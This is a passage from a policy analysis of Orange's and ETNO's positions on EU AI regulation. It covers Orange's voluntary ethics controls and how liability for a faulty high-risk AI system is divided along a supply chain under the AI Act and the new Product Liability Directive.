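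Work on the standards was still going on in late November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho wanted the Commission to make the process more transparent. Her concern is relevant to companies like Orange, which has a research programme on ethical AI that takes part in standardisation. Émilie Sirvent-Hien, who runs the programme, said so in the 2025 Orange interview, but did not say which standards it works on. Companies have technical knowledge that standards bodies need, but under self-assessment they may help write the standards and then judge whether their own systems meet them.

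### Orange's own controls

Orange introduced several voluntary controls before the AI Act became law. The first was the April 2020 charter for inclusive AI from Orange and Arborus, an association that promotes gender equality at work. It contains seven commitments, and the first signatories included Danone, EDF and L'Oréal. Any company could sign it online. (Orange dates its signature to 2025 on its lobbying page, which is five years too late.)

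The charter led to a label called GEEIS-AI, which Orange obtained later in 2020. According to Orange, the certification company Bureau Veritas audited its efforts to promote diversity and avoid discrimination in its AI, including in human resources, before it received the label. This is the clearest case of an outside body checking Orange's AI practices, but Orange did not report any tests of the accuracy or security of individual systems. Orange had also helped to launch the charter behind the label, so it was not fully independent of the scheme that certified it.

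Orange created its Data and AI Ethics Council in March 2021. According to Orange, the council had 11 independent members in 2022, but its chair was Michaël Trabbia, then the company's chief technology and innovation officer. The council gives the executive committee advisory opinions on general questions and on projects submitted to it. For example, it studied seven uses of an image recognition service from Orange Business. Such project reviews are closer to a check before sale, but the council cannot block a product and may never see a risky project if nobody submits it.

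The council also drew up the ethics charter that Orange (2022) adopted. The charter's six principles include human supervision, non-discrimination, privacy and a clear chain of responsibility. Orange promises to check the robustness of its AI "according to needs and risks", so that systems work even in degraded conditions. The charter does not require outside assessment before sale or specify what result would stop a launch.

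Orange Business has added an internal body to rate the risk of each AI project, and a committee for difficult cases. It also tested Live Intelligence, its generative AI product, on 50,000 employees before launch. In his article for The European Files, Zerbib called for robust testing before any wide use of AI because models can hallucinate (present false statements as fact). These measures and the article show that Orange accepts the need for testing, but not that it wants somebody else to do it.

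### Did Orange anticipate the AI Act?

In the 2025 Orange interview, Adle-Aiguier said the company had prepared early for the AI Act through its seat on the High-Level Expert Group, its White Paper contribution, and the processes and training that put its ethics charter into practice.

The dates only partly support her claim. Orange obtained the label before the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and created the council a month before the proposal. But it adopted the ethics charter in November 2022, when the draft law was already public. The charter's principles overlap with the Act's requirements on human oversight, robustness and discrimination. This is to be expected, because Orange based them on European and international recommendations, and the expert group's guidelines also shaped the Commission's plans.

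Orange's response to the White Paper is the weakest part of the claim. Preparing it may have led staff to study the Commission's plans early, but Orange has not linked its response to any particular measure. The plans also changed, and a company that prepared closely for the White Paper would have expected a list of sectors and a larger role for outside assessors than the later plans gave them.

Orange also gives conflicting accounts of whether its commitments or the regulation came first. Orange's *Ethical AI, our signature* claims that "regulation is catching up to the commitments we've already made", whereas Orange Business writes that the development of the Act "significantly influenced" its practices. Both can be partly true, because Orange had general principles early and seems to have developed more detailed procedures as the law took shape.

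Adle-Aiguier's more modest claim of "a head start" on compliance is easier to believe. Internal control requires a quality management system, and a company that already reviews its AI projects has some of the organisation it needs for one. Internal control also requires technical documentation for each high-risk system, which the ethics charter does not mention. The indicators that Sirvent-Hien described, such as the number of employees trained and projects analysed, measure activity, not whether the systems work safely. *Ethical AI, our signature* states that Orange develops all its new AI solutions according to the charter, but does not explain who verifies this.

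## Who should bear duties and liability along the supply chain

A high-risk AI system can pass its checks and still hurt someone, and several organisations have often worked on it. The law then has to settle which of them should have met the safety requirements and which must compensate the victim. As Wahl reported, the Commission did not want compensation to be harder to get for people harmed by AI than for people harmed by traditional products.

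Under fault-based liability, victims usually have to prove that the defendant was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant must pay even if it was careful. Many countries apply strict liability to the owners of cars and animals. The EU's product liability rules also impose strict liability, although the victim must still prove the defect and its link to the damage.

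Suppose software for prioritising emergency calls ranks a heart attack too low, and the ambulance arrives late. To prove fault, the patient must show what a careful developer or ambulance service would have done differently. To prove causation, he must show that better software would have brought help sooner and that earlier help would have prevented his injury. Most of the evidence is in a model, training data and call records that he cannot see. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but he still has to prove causation.

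### Contracts and the "polluter pays principle"

ETNO recommended in June 2020 that lawmakers apply the same liability rules to every technology instead of writing specific ones for AI. It noted that consumers already had contractual rights under EU laws on goods, digital content and telecom services. It said companies in a supply chain should state in their contracts which of them is responsible for harm. ETNO conceded that attributing liability for fully autonomous systems would become "inherently more difficult", but did not explain how a contract could deal with harm that neither party had foreseen.

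If the EU did tighten liability, ETNO wanted more of it to fall on hardware manufacturers and software developers. It argued that the last link in the chain, such as the deployer or trader, "must not be left alone". ETNO called this the "polluter pays principle", after the rule in environmental law that whoever causes pollution should bear its cost.

A telecom company that buys AI and resells it has good reason to want this. Customers know its name and will complain to it first, but the company often can't inspect or retrain the model. Its supplier may also be a much larger company whose standard terms cap its liability. One serious failure could then cost the reseller far more than it earned from the product.

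ETNO's reliance on contracts also has a weakness, because a small buyer can rarely negotiate better terms with a dominant supplier. Adle-Aiguier said in Orange's 2025 interview that the company puts AI ethics clauses in its supplier agreements, but she did not mention who pays if a supplier's system causes harm.

The comparison with pollution works best when one company makes a faulty product. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, imagines a harder case in which a hospital links AI systems from different vendors. One vendor updates its software for estimating patients' risk before surgery, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But a separate alarm system on the ward uses those risk scores, and the update makes its warnings less reliable, even though neither vendor has clearly done anything comparable to polluting.

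### Three organisations and one late ambulance

ETNO asked who would have to comply if a research institution developed an AI system, a company built it into a service, and a government agency used it in a high-risk setting. It left the question open. The ambulance example would fit this case if a research institute had written the software to sort recorded calls by urgency, a telecom company had built it into a service for business call centres, and a public ambulance service had then used it for emergency calls.

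If the flaw is in the institute's software, the "polluter pays principle" seems to make the institute liable. But ETNO noted that a developer may not know that its system will end up in a high-risk application. An institute that expected calls about late deliveries had little reason to test its software on calls about heart attacks. ETNO also wanted duties to fall on whoever was best suited to bear them, and only the ambulance service knew how it would use the software. Contracts could divide the final cost among the three, but the patient is not a party to them and would have to rely on existing liability law.

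The AI Act is clearer on compliance. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* sets out when another organisation takes over the provider's duties. The telecom company sold its service for ordinary call centres, which is not a high-risk use. The ambulance service changed the purpose to prioritising emergency calls, which the Act lists as high-risk, so the ambulance service becomes the provider and must arrange the conformity assessment.

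The telecom company must still help. Since the Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act in July 2026, this help has explicitly included technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. But the company does not have to provide any of this if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in its terms could therefore leave the ambulance service, at the end of the supply chain, to do all the work alone.

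If the telecom company had advertised the service for emergency calls, it would be the provider and the ambulance service would be a deployer with lighter duties. The institute would have to agree in writing with the company on what information and technical access to give it. The institute would be exempt from this requirement if it had published the software under a free and open-source licence, unless the software was a general-purpose AI model.

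Resellers should pay particular attention to branding. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. In 2021, ETNO and GSMA welcomed heavier duties for providers than for users and distributors, since often only the provider can tell whether a system needs an update. They thought distributors should at most have to ask for proof of compliance. (The three factors for judging high-risk uses, attributed earlier to Orange, are in fact the associations' proposal and come from the same joint paper.)

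It is less clear when a change of purpose makes a company a provider. Schnurr sees a clear case when a company uses a general-purpose AI system to build a tool that ranks job applicants. He is less sure about a company whose recruiters rank applicants themselves but ask a general assistant to summarise CVs. A low threshold would make many ordinary users providers. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on the question.

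### Who pays the patient

The AI Act does not specify who compensates the patient. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. The 1985 directive still governs older products, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own.

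Under the new directive, the telecom company is the manufacturer of the call-sorting product and is liable if a defect in it injured the patient, even if the defect came from the institute's software. The patient can also sue the institute. The institute has a defence if the defect resulted from the company's design or instructions. The directive does not cover open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If both are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. Neither can limit its liability to the patient by contract.

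The company's best defence is probably that its product was not defective, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen its use for emergency calls. Using the software does not in itself make the ambulance service liable under the directive, so the patient would need a separate claim against the service under national law. The ambulance service would count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the product and put it into service, but it is uncertain whether giving the product a new purpose would be enough. The ambulance service could therefore have all the provider's duties under the AI Act while the telecom company and the institute face the product liability claim.

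The directive also makes it easier for patients to prove their claims. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect, causation or both, the court must presume what the patient cannot prove, provided the patient shows that it is likely. The court must also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered. The defendant can rebut these presumptions.

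The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It would not compensate someone merely because an agency's software wrongly refused them a benefit or a recruitment system discriminated against them. It therefore excludes many of the harms that led the EU to classify some AI uses as high-risk.

### Illegal content as a comparison

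In April 2021, Orange took a position similar to ETNO's on a different subject, the proposed Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services. Orange (2021) wanted illegal content removed "as close to the source as possible", by the online platforms that spread content to the public. It said companies that only carry data, store temporary copies or provide cloud storage should have to act only when an authority orders them to block something.

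Orange argued that a network provider neither knows nor controls what passes through its network. ETNO made a similar argument about AI, also wanting duties to fall on those able to prevent the harm. Correcting a model can protect every customer who uses it, just as removing a post from a platform makes it unavailable to all users. ETNO and GSMA (2023) also wanted the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, to make the products businesses buy more secure.

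But a company that resells AI is rarely as passive as a network carrying other people's data. It chooses the supplier, decides what purpose to sell the system for and may put its own name on it. Content is also usually illegal before it reaches the network, whereas the call-sorting software became dangerous only when the ambulance service used it for emergencies. Orange's paper was about who should remove content, not who should compensate victims.

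The two positions are equally consistent with a preference for placing duties on whoever has knowledge and control and with a preference for placing them on somebody other than telecom companies. A better test would be a case in which Orange developed the AI itself and would be liable under the same principle.

### The Parliament's case for strict liability

In October 2020, the European Parliament proposed a different approach in its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, asking the Commission to make the "operators" of high-risk AI strictly liable. Operators included whoever benefited from a system and controlled the risk of using it, such as the ambulance service. They also included whoever continuously shaped the technology and provided data and essential support, unless product liability law already applied to them. A telecom company that ran an AI service for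 its customers might fall into this second group. The Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The Parliament argued that people harmed by AI in public places often do not know that a system is operating and have no contract with its operator. They would normally have to prove fault, which is difficult when the system is opaque. The resolution compared the operator to a car owner, who controls a risk to others. Operators could not have avoided liability by showing that they had been careful or that the system had acted autonomously, and only *force majeure* would have excused them.

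Operators of high-risk AI would have needed insurance. Compensation for death or injury would have been limited to 2 million euros in total for all victims of the same operation of a system. The law would have presumed operators of other AI to be at fault, but they could have rebutted this by showing, for example, that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed updates.

ETNO's paper, published four months before the resolution, contains the basis of a reply to it. A user who can't discover a flaw can do little to prevent it, while the developer can correct it for everyone. Strict liability might also lead a hospital or ambulance service to keep an older, less accurate system. Cars are an imperfect comparison too, because insurers have long records of road accidents but, as the Parliament acknowledged, lacked comparable data on AI.

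Much of the disagreement disappears if the law decides separately who pays the victim and who finally bears the cost. Suppose a court awards the patient 1 million euros and finds that the telecom company had 60% of the control over the risk and the ambulance service 40%. Under the Parliament's plan, if both were liable as operators, the patient could collect everything from the ambulance service, which could then claim 600,000 euros from the company and bear only 400,000 itself. But if a contract capped the company's liability at 100,000 euros and the courts enforced it, the ambulance service would bear 900,000 euros. The Parliament therefore asked the Commission to consider rules against such clauses, even between businesses.

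The Parliament has the better argument on compensating victims, who should not have to work out which company in a supply chain made the mistake. ETNO is more convincing on how the companies should ultimately divide the cost, though its preference for contracts could defeat its own aim.

### The laws that followed

The Commission did not adopt the Parliament's plan. In September 2022, it proposed an AI Liability Directive and a revision of the Product Liability Directive. The AI Liability Directive would have kept fault as the basis of claims but made fault and causation easier to prove, through disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and a limited presumption of causation. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2022) criticised the two proposals as "half-hearted".

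Member states were still commenting on the *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* two years later (Council of the European Union, 2024). Euronews (2025) reported in February that both the technology lobby and consumer organisations had doubted the need for rules beyond the revised Product Liability Directive. The Commission announced that month that it planned to withdraw the proposal, and did so later in the year. Civil society groups objected in a letter that Euronews reported in April, warning that victims in some member states would have a better chance of compensation than those in others.

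The withdrawal left the EU without a liability law specific to AI, which was the most important thing ETNO had asked for. The new Product Liability Directive applies to software in general and, as ETNO wanted, puts some of the burden upstream by making developers of defective components liable. A distributor is generally not liable if it identifies its own supplier, or a responsible company in the EU, within a month of the victim's request. Manufacturers can also be liable for failing to provide safety updates, which ETNO had wanted the law to require.

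The directive is less favourable to a company that sells another developer's AI under its own brand, because that company counts as a manufacturer. Network providers are less exposed because the directive's recitals exclude internet access from the digital services that count as part of a product. Under the recitals, a product that becomes unsafe when its connection fails may itself be defective. If a heart monitor depends on a hospital's connection, this directs the product liability claim towards the monitor's maker.

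Orange has made no known public statement on either liability directive. ETNO's Artificial Intelligence Task Force dealt with product liability as well as AI regulation, but its listed chair came from Telenor, and ETNO's page does not describe Orange's role. The "clear chain of responsibility" in Orange's ethics charter is compatible with both ETNO's approach and the Parliament's.
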